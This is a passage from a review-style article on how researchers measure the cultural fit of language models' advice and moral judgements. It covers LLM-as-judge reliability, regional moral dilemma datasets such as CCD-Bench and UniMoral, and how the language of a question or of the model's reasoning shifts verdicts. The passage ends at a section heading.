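Correlation measures whether the judge and the human put the answers in a similar order. In an advice audit, a judge can therefore correlate well with a human and still give different scores. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as judge, with one human annotator on 1,238 answers, using four scores. On one score they correlated at 0.88 but gave the same number only 22% of the time, because the judge averaged 1.56 and the human 0.77. On two others, the judge's scores were about ten times as high as the human's, and weighted kappa was about 0.1. On the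 fourth, weighted kappa was 0.83.

A judge that consistently scores too high can still detect a change, such as the drop in individualism when a user adds "I am from Nigeria". But its scores aren't a reliable measure of how far the advice is from a Nigerian anchor, because that requires the judge to use the scale as Nigerians would.

### When the judge shares the model's bias

Suppose Nigerian raters would score a model's advice at 4.5 for individualism without a country label and 4.1 with one. A judge trained on much the same text as the model might rate advice like "decide what you need, then tell your family" as ordinary good sense and score everything 0.7 lower, at 3.8 and 3.4. The label would still lower the score by 0.4, but the gap between the advice and the anchor would shrink by 0.7, so the bias the judge shares with the model would hide some of the skew. A second judge with the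 same bias would agree closely with the first, so comparing their scores wouldn't reveal the error.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found evidence that judges do share blind spots. They compared five judges with human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, about health, finance and everyday life. Three people had rated each answer. The average correlations were:

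| What was rated | Between judges | Between people | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality, against checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of that level. Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to the judges' shared opinion, but not to the human one. The judges did much better on task quality, where raters could check the answer against explicit requirements. Human raters also correlate weakly with one another, so even a perfect judge would correlate weakly with any single rater.

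Other tests fit the same pattern. In *The Culture Within* (2026), judges deciding whether an answer followed a documented cultural norm had a kappa of 0.72 to 0.73 with human annotators. *CURE* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.79 for whether answers to cultural questions were correct, close to the 0.82 among its trained annotators. In about a third of the serious disagreements in that audit, norms conflicted and the judge missed which one took priority, which is what an advice audit is meant to score.

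A judge's reliability also differs between communities. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities rated AI-generated stories about their own cultures. Five judges' scores correlated at 0.67 to 0.80 with those of Hausa raters, but none correlated statistically significantly with those of AmaXhosa raters after correction for multiple tests. According to *JuICE* (2026), Son and colleagues found that judges often default to middling scores in languages with little training text. On a scale from collectivist to individualist, this would make individualist advice look more balanced in Yoruba than in English, which a researcher could mistake for cultural adaptation.

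Using people from the relevant culture avoids some of these problems but raises the question of which people. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had five American and five Chinese annotators rate 626 images of food, fashion and architecture. Each group was fairly consistent, with reliability scores of 0.86 and 0.74, but the two groups' ratings correlated at −0.12. For example, convenience-store food suggests low quality to many Americans and a fresh, reliable meal to many Chinese people. The researchers had chosen many of the images to divide the groups, so the correlation is little guide to how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. It does show that averaging ratings across both groups can produce a score that reflects neither group's view.

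The six models that rated the same images were closer to the Chinese group overall. Much of this closeness arose because the models rarely gave low ratings, which happened to match the more generous group on the disputed images. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. An audit of advice could do the same for, say, Nigerian women in their twenties and their parents' generation.

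### What good advice would be

A difference between a model's advice and any of these benchmarks is a fault only if the advice should have matched the benchmark. People disagree about whether it should, and better data won't settle that disagreement. Suppose a 31-year-old pharmacist lives with her husband's parents and has a two-year-old. The family wants her to stop working. She writes that she enjoys her job, hates the arguments, and doesn't want to be the person who breaks up the household.

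An adviser who follows local norms might suggest that she take a year's leave or ask a respected aunt to speak for her, because she depends on this family for a home and childcare and will have to live with them afterwards. A foreign technology company also has no mandate to reform how families work. Tavakoli similarly recommends that counsellors adapt the content of their advice, as well as its style, to a client's culture. But the norm is what she and her family are arguing about, and a national average includes the views of her in-laws and everyone else who would benefit from her giving way. If 70% of the country thinks mothers should stay at home, many people may disapprove of her, but that doesn't settle whether she should resign.

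Defenders of local norms can reply that a culture is more than its majority opinion. The same country has working mothers, grandmothers who regret having stopped work, and accepted ways to bargain with in-laws, and a good local adviser knows about all of them. This is a strong reply, but accepting it means no longer judging advice against the survey average, because someone has to choose which local people the model should resemble.

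Others would base advice on individual rights and personal autonomy in every culture. They would tell her that the decision is hers, ask whether anyone has threatened her, and probably advise her to keep an income of her own. People who most need protection from their families often live among neighbours who would side with the family, so advice that follows local opinion fails them first. Critics answer that ranking independence above belonging itself reflects one culture's values, and that the adviser faces none of the consequences if she loses her home.

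But having the right to decide doesn't oblige her to choose independence. An adviser can insist that nobody may force her to resign and still help her resign gracefully if she wants to. This distinction makes the position much easier to defend across cultures, but it leaves most of her question open, because she already knows she could refuse and wants to know whether she should.

Starting from her own values seems to avoid both difficulties. The adviser would notice that she wants to keep her job and keep the peace, and help her work out which she would give up last. This approach also fits the finding that people in the same country want very different answers. Kirk and colleagues raise the main worry, that people's preferences can conflict with the interests of others or, through short-sightedness or missing information, with their own. For example, a woman who has learned since childhood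 to give way may sincerely prefer to do so. A model that serves whoever is writing would also help the pharmacist's mother-in-law just as readily if she wrote first and asked how to get the pharmacist to resign.

But an adviser can follow someone's values without granting their first request. It can explain to the mother-in-law what five years away would do to the pharmacist's career, and ask what she would want for her own daughter. It can also help her express her worries about the child without helping her pressure the pharmacist. That limit on pressure has to come from a view about the pharmacist's rights, since the mother-in-law's own values may not include it.

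If the aim is advice that the pharmacist would endorse on reflection, the natural measure is her own opinion of it a year or so later. Neither the advice audits nor the preference datasets include that. PRISM and Community Alignment recorded which answers people liked just after reading them, before anyone had acted on them.

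## Moral dilemma datasets built for particular regions and cultures

A dilemma dataset collects hundreds or thousands of situations like that of the pharmacist, whose in-laws provide her childcare and who doesn't want to break up the household. Each situation usually comes with a few fixed courses of action, so that researchers can compare the choices of models and people. A survey could ask her whether mothers of young children should work, but not what she should do in her own situation.

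A dilemma forces a choice between two good things and includes details that no survey item has room for, such as who pays and who would be hurt. The researcher can also ask for the reasons behind the choice. But as with free-text advice, the choice depends on facts as well as values, which makes it harder to interpret.

### Translating, generating and collecting dilemmas

The cheapest way to build a dataset in several languages is to write the questions in English and translate them. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) used Google Translate to translate 500 English questions, such as "Is it wrong to lie to authorities to protect others?", into Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Another set poses trolley problems in more than a hundred languages. Because the problems are the same in every language, they can't explain differences in the answers. But lying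 to the authorities means something different where the police take bribes, and a list written in English is unlikely to include a question about dowry.

*MET* (2026) describes adapting a dilemma as well as translating it. In its example, a dilemma about racism between Black and white people becomes one about discrimination against ethnic minorities, and the proposed remedy changes to match. The adapted dilemma is more familiar to its readers but no longer quite the same, which weakens comparisons between languages.

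A model can write far more dilemmas than people can. According to Didenko and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote more than 50,000 for the English dataset DailyDilemmas, based on everyday actions that people disagree about, and the dataset keeps 1,360 of them. Each ends in a choice between doing something and not doing it. But the model writing the dilemmas and the models being tested may share assumptions about what people argue about and what they could sensibly do. If GPT-4 never includes the option of asking a respected aunt to speak to the family, no tested model can choose it.

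Researchers can also collect dilemmas from the people who face them. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,618 real dilemmas in their Moral Dilemma Dataset. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) explains that the dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. Models reproduced people's verdicts only where people largely agreed. The dataset represents only the problems of people who post on an English-language forum.

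Dilemma datasets from different places also differ in ways other than culture. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compares 847 posts from the same forum with 1,048 Chinese dilemmas, which the researchers adapted from a multiple-choice benchmark to match the forum's format. They warn that any difference in results between the two sets may come from structure as well as culture.

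### Ten answers from ten regions

Rahman and Salam (2026) built the cultural conflict in *CCD-Bench* into the answers. They took 2,182 open-ended questions about family, work, education, wellness, science, the arts and lifestyle from an existing benchmark. An illustrative question is how a family should share its responsibilities, which people might settle by age, by ability or by treating men and women equally. For each question, an OpenAI reasoning model wrote ten one-sentence answers, one for each of the GLOBE project's clusters of countries. It used descriptions of each cluster's values and did not name any cultures in the answers. Six people then checked that every answer would seem reasonable in its region and differed from the other nine.

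Seventeen models chose one answer to each question and explained why. Random choice would give each region 10%.

| Cluster | Average share of choices |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. It was the most common choice in every subject area, and its share was largest in questions about family (23.9%). Rahman and Salam rotated the options so that each region's answer appeared about equally often in each position, so option order doesn't explain the preference. The result fits the models' positions near Protestant Europe on the Inglehart–Welzel map. It also supports the finding that the developer's country matters little, since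 the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen fell into different groups, each alongside American models. The sub-Saharan answers were chosen slightly more often than the Anglo ones, so "Western" is too broad a description of the preference.

The Nordic preference is harder to interpret because Rahman and Salam compare the models with chance, not with people. Egyptians might also pick the Nordic answer more often than any other. The ten answers also reflect one model's idea of each region. If it wrote tactful compromises for the Nordic countries and orders from an elder for the Middle East, the other models may have preferred the tact. The six reviewers' approval is only modest reassurance, because they can't have known all ten regions firsthand.

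The models' reasons don't fit the Nordic label neatly either. The researchers had invited them to refer to GLOBE's nine value dimensions. In-group collectivism (loyalty to one's family and close group) appeared in 38.2% of explanations, performance orientation (rewarding achievement) in 37.1%, future orientation (planning ahead) in 35.0%, and institutional collectivism (sharing resources and acting together) in 33.5%. Gender egalitarianism appeared in only 5.7%, perhaps because few of the questions raised gender, and assertiveness in only 5.2%.

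Most explanations (87.9%) mentioned at least two dimensions, but a model that mentions many values doesn't necessarily choose answers from many regions. Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned at least two in 98.6% of its explanations and had the strongest Nordic preference of any model.

All the questions were in English, which Rahman and Salam acknowledge may have pushed the models towards Anglo-American values. Their results therefore can't separate the models' default values from the effect of prompting in English.

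### Recording the values of the people who answer

Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, collected people's answers to moral dilemmas and measured their values. Their dataset, UniMoral, covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They began with 16 dilemmas from three established psychological tests and had Llama 3.1 70B write similar ones, each centered on a factor such as relationships, politeness or the law. They added 200 dilemmas from Reddit, reworded by a Llama model. Every dilemma had two possible actions. They then machine-translated everything from English and checked the translations by hand.

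In each language, three people answered each dilemma. Some only chose an action, while others also explained their choice and rated how much emotions, culture, relationships and other factors influenced it. The participants then filled in Hofstede's values survey and a questionnaire about moral foundations. Judging by the number of answers, only about 110 people took part in each language. All were recruited through a website for paid online studies.

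Arabic and Hindi speakers gave more weight to sacred values than the other groups, and Chinese speakers gave more weight to politeness. But on the two questionnaires combined, Chinese speakers were closer to English and Spanish speakers than to Arabic or Hindi speakers. This is a reason not to treat "non-Western" as a single culture, although Chinese people who take paid surveys on an international website may not be typical.

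Kumar and Jurgens also report that people chose the first and second actions about equally often, and they interpret this as a sign that preferences vary. But the order of the two actions was presumably arbitrary, so the split could be even if everyone agreed on every dilemma.

Researchers can use the value profiles to test whether a model can predict a person's choices from their values. Kumar and Jurgens tried this with three small models, giving them a person's moral scores, Hofstede scores, self-description or earlier choices. On average, none of this information made the predictions significantly better than chance. Larger models might do better, but another possible explanation is that people's general values are weak predictors of their choices in particular cases. If so, a model could match a country's survey scores and still give advice that few people there would give.

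UniMoral's judgements are native to each language but its scenarios are not, although *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which reuses the dataset, describes both as native. UniMoral shows what Arabic speakers think about problems that researchers first wrote in English, but not which problems they would have raised themselves.

### Datasets from Indonesia, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and China

Four recent datasets each cover a single country. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) covers Indonesia, *BengaliMoralBench* (Ridoy, Wasi and Tonmoy, 2025) covers Bangladesh, *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) covers Sri Lanka, and *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers China.

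| Country | Who wrote the items | What the models' answers are scored against | Agreement among local people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | GPT-4o, from news stories | The choices of 185 Indonesians, five per question | Slight (kappa of 0.17 to 0.19) |
| Bangladesh | 30 native Bengali speakers | Labels the writers agreed on | High (kappa of 0.87), after training |
| Sri Lanka | People and language models | A fixed answer key | No sample of the public answered the items |
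| China | Language models, with human revision | Prepared options and expected arguments | No sample of the public answered the items |

Only the Indonesian dataset allows a comparison with a range of local opinion. Supryadi and colleagues collected 279,362 headlines from the news site Kompas and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o selected the headlines that suggested a conflict of values and turned those stories into dilemmas with four options. Two native speakers, both doctoral students, rejected 241 of the 2,075 dilemmas and corrected 121. Each of the remaining 1,834 concerns one of the five principles of Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology: religion, humanity, unity, democracy and social justice. The problems are therefore local, but an American model selected the stories and wrote the options.

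The main score is the share of a question's five respondents who chose the same option as the model. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 50 models, at 0.515, when the prompt contained only the dilemma. Supryadi and colleagues describe scores of this size as substantial misalignment with Indonesian preferences. But a model that chose the most popular option every time would score only 0.616, because the respondents disagreed so much.

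The Indonesians agreed with one another less than GPT-5.4 agreed with them. If the four answer letters were about equally popular overall, a kappa of 0.19 means that two respondents gave the same answer about 39% of the time, so an average respondent would score about 0.39 against the others. This kind of score rewards choosing the most popular answer, and GPT-5.4 chose the most popular option, or one tied for most popular, on 73% of the questions. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it represents Indonesian values better than the respondents do. Each question also had only five respondents, and another five might have favored a different answer.

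Models generally scored lowest on religion and unity, which Supryadi and colleagues attribute to a weak grasp of local values. But people also agreed least about unity, which limited how high models could score, and the religion score is based on only 92 questions. People disagree about dilemmas outside Indonesia too. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged which action was better in 100 of the English DailyDilemmas, and their kappa was only 0.32 to 0.36.

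Telling the models to answer as an Indonesian guided by Pancasila slightly lowered GPT-5.4's score, to 0.503, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.425 to 0.504. Some of the gains from this prompt may have little to do with values. Without it, one very small Qwen model scored 0.012, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to return a usable answer letter.

Supryadi and colleagues also removed the options and let models answer freely. Most models proposed cooperation that would satisfy everyone, often in more than 75% of their answers, while people's choices were spread more evenly across five ways of handling conflict. The format must account for part of this difference, because models could always propose cooperation. People had to choose from four options, which usually represented four different approaches and didn't always include cooperation.

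For the Bangladeshi set, Ridoy and colleagues had local people write all 3,000 single-sentence items, on subjects such as rickshaw fares, religious schooling and support for elders. Half describe ethical behaviour and half unethical behaviour. In one, the speaker says they made it clear at the start of marriage talks that dowry was out of the question. The Bengali annotators labelled this ethical, but a model judged that it failed the standard of justice, according to the expanded version of the set (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026). The model may have misread the sentence or associated Bangladesh with dowry. The annotators' label rejects the custom, so a model that imitated local practice by accepting dowry would have gone against local judgement.

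The expanded version reports accuracies of about 95% for GPT-4o-mini under each of three ethical frameworks. A one-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than guessing, and two small models built for South Asian languages scored between 53% and 71%. The best scores are weak evidence of whose values a model would favour in a conflict, because the researchers had removed most of the conflict from the dataset. In a pilot, agreement between annotators (kappa) rose from 0.61 to 0.87 after workshops and clearer instructions, and reviewers later dropped 94 items that remained ambiguous or disputed. One of the remaining items describes a parent who reminds a son to look left and right before crossing the road. The dataset's human score of 100% also seems to come from the agreed labels rather than a separate test.

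Muthugala and colleagues first tried to find out what Sri Lankans value. They surveyed 205 people online in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 candidate values, and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. With so few respondents, a value endorsed by 52% of them could easily lack majority support among Sri Lankans, even if the sample was otherwise representative. A value could also pass the threshold overall while most Tamils rejected it.

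The benchmark has 1,000 items in Sinhala and English, but none in Tamil. Each item presents two statements, and the model must decide whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable. The team adapted 491 items from an existing set of Sinhala questions and generated 509 new scenarios, which people then checked. The models were unreliable, especially in Sinhala, but the answer key is fixed, so an answer is marked wrong even when it matches the view of a large minority of Sri Lankans.

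The 10,000 Chinese dilemmas describe situations in much more detail. In one, a pesticide dealer in northern China has three months before the government bans the highly toxic products the family has sold for three generations. Residues have poisoned the rivers and villagers are protesting, but farmers don't trust the alternatives, the dealer's father calls the change a betrayal, and rivals threaten a boycott. Models answer in their own words. Two Chinese judge models then match each answer to one or more of four prepared options, each with about 13 expected arguments, and count how many of those arguments the answer contains. GPT-5.1 scored highest of the eight models in every category.

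Hao and colleagues decide part of the moral question in advance, because they start each dilemma from a value such as environmental safety and then add pressures that might lead someone to fall short of it. The father's loyalty to the family trade is therefore an obstacle to doing right, though another writer might have treated it as a competing good. Scoring answers by counting the expected arguments they include also favors thorough answers, whatever they recommend.

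Researchers have less data for the Arab world. *PalmX 2025* (2025) lists several Arabic cultural datasets, including 8,700 yes-or-no questions about Arab values that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote and 3,500 hand-written commonsense questions about 13 countries. None of the listed datasets records what Arabs would do in a dilemma, so the closest substitute is the answers from UniMoral's Arabic speakers. There seems to be no comparable dataset with local answers for sub-Saharan Africa, and a model generated the African options in CCD-Bench.

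### Judging, predicting and deciding

Scores from these datasets are also hard to compare because the tasks differ. The Bengali prompts ask whether an act meets an ethical standard, while the Indonesian dilemmas ask what the reader would do. The Indonesian prompt in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), which combines Chinese, Indonesian and Sri Lankan dilemmas, tells the model to choose the action closest to the judgement of most Indonesians. A model could predict that judgement correctly and still advise a user to do the opposite.

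*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests how far such answers can diverge. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The researchers varied how serious the crime was and whether the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each prompt asks whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself would. Including variations in wording, there were 1,296 prompts, and the researchers gave each one to six models three times.

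In one scenario, a person sees their best friend break into a home and steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. When asked whether people actually report such a crime, it answered no, because loyalty may override the impulse to report it.

The other models showed the same split. Across the scenarios, each model's median rate of answering that reporting was right exceeded 90%, and it varied little with how close the witness was to the culprit. The models predicted that people would report much less often, and these predictions depended heavily on that closeness. The models' own decisions were nearer to their judgements of what was right than to their predictions.

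The researchers see this as a failure to apply social sensitivity that the models evidently have. But they note that people's moral judgements also differ from their predictions. Someone can expect most people to protect a brother while thinking that they shouldn't. The study also doesn't establish that the models' predictions are accurate. Four people checked 80 scenarios, but the researchers asked them whether someone should report the crime, not whether people usually do. The prompts don't mention a country, so the results don't show whether models expect more loyalty to relatives in Jakarta than in Oslo.

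A woman who asks whether to report her brother may want to know what is right, what other people do or what she could live with afterwards, and her adviser has to work out which. None of the three questions in the study tests whether a model can do this, and a model's advice may differ from its answers to all three. In Didenko and colleagues' scenarios, models chose the more emancipative or secular option less often when advising than when judging, so a dataset of judgements alone may overstate how far a model's advice departs from local values.

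## The language of the question and languages with little training data

Researchers have mostly questioned models in English, but the medical student might write in Mandarin, Hindi or Igbo. A model learns each language largely from text written by its speakers, so its advice in Mandarin might be closer to what Chinese people tell one another. But it might instead give her the same advice it would give an English speaker, written in Mandarin.

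### The same questions in Chinese and English

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, presented the best-known evidence that the language of a question affects the answer. They gave seven psychological tests to a GPT-4 model and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5, running each test 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English. Four tests measured whether the answers put the group or the individual first. In three of them, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" (an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*). In the fourth, they chose between pairs of circles, where more overlap meant a closer tie between a person and their relatives, friends or colleagues.

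The other three tests measured styles of thinking. The models judged whether personality or circumstances explained someone's behaviour, whether to accept a logical argument with an absurd conclusion, and how likely a situation was to change (for example, whether two fighting kindergarteners might become lovers as adults). When asked in Chinese, both models leaned more towards the group, gave more weight to circumstances and expected more change. Psychologists have reported similar differences between Chinese and American people. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) quotes two of the researchers, who call the effects medium to large by behavioural science standards.

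Lu and colleagues also asked GPT to recommend one of two slogans for an insurance company, "Your future, your peace of mind" or "Your family's future, your promise". GPT tended to recommend the first in English and the second in Chinese. This task is closer to advice than a rating scale is, but the result doesn't show that GPT valued families more in Chinese. A request in Chinese suggests that the customers are Chinese, and a marketing adviser might pick the family slogan for them whatever the adviser's own values.

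In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) object that each test had only 4 to 12 items. Repeating an item 100 times shows how consistently a model answers it but doesn't show whether a different item would give the same result. They tested eight newer models on 30 to 60 items per experiment and found almost no consistent effect of language. In the largest experiment, the average difference between Chinese and English was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

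Their replication differs too much from the original study to settle the matter. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, and they replaced the collectivism scales with questions about how likely people and relationships were to improve. In another experiment, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which could hide any effect of the language itself. On the circles test, which they copied most closely, ERNIE again answered differently in the two languages, but the other models didn't.

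Other results are just as mixed. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's survey answers came close to China's when the questions were in Simplified Chinese. But Durmus and colleagues had earlier found that translating questions into a language did not make an Anthropic model's answers most similar to those of that language's speakers. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, asking in the local language moved Claude's and Gemini's advice slightly in opposite directions.

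A model can also write a language perfectly and still give advice that seems foreign to its speakers. In Asia Times, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes a friend who asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. ChatGPT replied in flawless Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly, and consider cutting off relatives who ignored his boundaries.

Barkin then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on *malu*, a word usually translated as "shame" but closer to an awareness of one's place among other people. The models' definitions included this social side. But when a scenario merely used the word, their responses presented it as a private feeling to manage through self-reflection and confidence-building. Barkin gives no counts, so we can't tell how common this is, but it fits the gap between a model's knowledge and its default answers that Tao and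 colleagues found with Jordan.

### What else changes with the language

If a model tells the student to obey her parents when the prompt is in Mandarin but not when it is in English, the reason may be that the Mandarin prompt used a stronger word for "duty". For *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), native speakers compared the World Values Survey's English questionnaire with the versions in their own languages and noted where one was more leading or more strongly worded. The researchers left these differences in because people in each country had answered those versions. That makes sense for comparing a model with a country, but it makes it harder to tell whether a model's answers in two languages differ because of the language or the wording.

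The survey has official translations in many languages. Liu and colleagues explain that its teams translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. Researchers who write their own dilemmas usually have to rely on machine translation.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how much the translation matters, though for political rather than cultural values. They gave the Political Compass questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French. On each of its two axes, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and another language, although some of those pairs were nearly tied. With new translations of the questionnaire, the general pattern held, but particular shifts changed in size and sometimes in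 direction. It is therefore safer to claim that models answer differently in Spanish than that a given model moves left in Spanish.

The results also depend on which languages and questions are tested. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber and colleagues, who found very few differences in models' answers across five Western European languages on questions from voting-advice websites.

Translation can also change how formal or colloquial a text is and add clues about where the writer lives. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* used language models to translate posts and instructed them to adapt the posts culturally where appropriate. In one post, YouTube became the Chinese app Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat link. A model that answers the Chinese version differently may be responding to these details as well as to the language.

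Language is also an unreliable sign of which country a user is from. Someone writing in Spanish could be in Madrid or Mexico City, and a student in Lagos may well write in English. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang worries about people in Singapore and Malaysia who use English with a model trained mostly on American text. If English does lead to individualist advice, these users would get it too.

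A model may not reason in the user's language. Barkin cites an Oxford study which found that models do their core reasoning in English and translate at the end. Researchers can't easily change that internal processing, but many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a prompt can change the language of that text.

### Separating the question from the reasoning

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, by Li, Kang and De Bie, separates the effect of the language a dilemma is written in from the effect of the language the model reasons in. Most studies change both together. The researchers translated Reddit dilemmas into Chinese and Chinese dilemmas into English. Models then judged whether the writer was in the wrong under four conditions, which paired an English or Chinese story with English or Chinese reasoning. Nine models completed all four.

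Let $Y(s,r)$ be the percentage of writers a model finds in the wrong when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $r$, with $E$ for English and $C$ for Chinese. The effect of the story's language is the average change when only that language changes:

$$\Delta_{story} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(C,E) - Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) - Y(E,C)|\big)$$

The effect of the reasoning language is defined in the same way:

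$$\Delta_{reasoning} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(E,C) - Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) - Y(C,E)|\big)$$

Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave these results on the Reddit dilemmas:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the reasoning language moved the rate by 21.2 and 26.5 points, an average of 23.9. Changing the story's language moved it by 2.5 and 2.8 points, an average of about 2.7. Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right cells would show a drop of 24 points, but not that nearly all of it came from the reasoning language.

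ERNIE is the extreme case. Across the nine models, the paper reports average effects of 7.2 points for reasoning and 3.5 for the story on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese dilemmas. The rates for each model in its appendix give different averages (11.3 and 7.2 for Reddit, 6.2 and 2.0 for Chinese). Reasoning has the larger effect either way, but the reported two-to-one ratio is only approximate. A repeat with Google Translate also found a larger effect for reasoning, so the choice of translator doesn't explain the difference.

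These averages understate how much the language of the question matters to a particular user. For most models, changing the story's language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language, or more. But the reversals from changing the story's language largely cancelled out in the averages, while those from reasoning in Chinese more often made the verdict lenient.

Reasoning in Chinese did not clearly shift the models toward Chinese values. The researchers estimated how strongly considerations such as care, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts, and the ranking of these considerations hardly changed between conditions (an average rank correlation of 0.88). The models mostly became more lenient, which may be because the Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts.

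Some individual answers do look cultural. In one Reddit story, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her after losing their apartment, to stop showering together. When prompted in English, a model judged her to be in the wrong for imposing a pointless rule on guests under great stress. When prompted in Chinese, it sided with her, partly because sharing a bath can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". The original post doesn't say that anyone is Chinese, so the language seems to have had the same effect as naming a country. This case isn't typical, because the researchers picked it for its change in verdict.

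The instruction about reasoning is the design's weak point. It told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". This is also a persona prompt, and Won and Hu found that personas and native-language answers produce different advice. When the researchers asked for Chinese answers based on English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Some models kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. Among the models that mostly followed the instruction, the reasoning effect on the Chinese dilemmas was still 1.6 times as large as the story effect.

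### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The broadest test of language is Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024). It builds on the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, giving about 40 million answers. The researchers wrote 460 such problems, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models with the options in both orders.

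The problems varied in six ways: species, gender, fitness, social status, age and the number of lives. For each one, the researchers recorded how often a model spared one kind of character over the other, such as the young over the old. They measured a model's misalignment with people as the straight-line distance between the model's six rates and people's six rates, which can range from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama family, scored below 0.6.

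The human answers are recorded by country and the models' answers by language, so Jin and colleagues had to match them. For countries with several languages, they averaged the model's scores across those languages, weighted by the number of speakers. But countries that share a language get the same model answers, as Spain and Mexico do for Spanish.

Answers varied across languages, but not along obvious cultural lines. When the researchers grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's answers, English, Finnish and Chinese fell into one group, and Georgian, Filipino and Maltese into another. These groups are hard to explain if the model's answers in each language reflect the values of its speakers.

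The study found no general disadvantage for smaller languages. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment was 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Malayalam and 0.37 in Luxembourgish, and for most models the score had almost no correlation with a language's number of speakers. But this correlation doesn't test whether models do worse in low-resource languages, which are those with little training text, because a widely spoken language can still have little text available. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and comparatively little text online, while Icelandic's few speakers write a great deal.

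The distance measure can also give a good score to a model that is guessing, because random guesses, like noisy survey answers, average out near the middle. A model that barely understood Yoruba could look well aligned with Yoruba speakers on questions where they were divided. GPT-4o mini had the worst score of all the models, largely because it nearly always chose the same side.

The newest models in that study date from 2024, and there seems to be no repeat with current ones. The nearest substitute is *One Model, Many Morals*, which tested 13 open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on moral dilemmas in six languages. It compared their answers with the majority choices of UniMoral's participants in each language, using F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1:

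| Language | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models matched English speakers' judgements far better than Hindi speakers'. The study interprets the gap as systematic differences in how models behave in each language, but the Hindi score is suspiciously low. A model that gave the same answer every time would score about 0.33 if people's choices split evenly between two options. The models may have been failing the task in Hindi, so the score alone can't show that their answers reflected values Hindi speakers reject.

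Qwen3.5-27B's explanations varied less across languages than the models' verdicts did. The explanations were based mainly on consequences in five of the languages and on duty in Hindi. Those in Chinese placed no special emphasis on harmony or the group, although Lu and colleagues' findings would suggest they should.

### Languages with little training text

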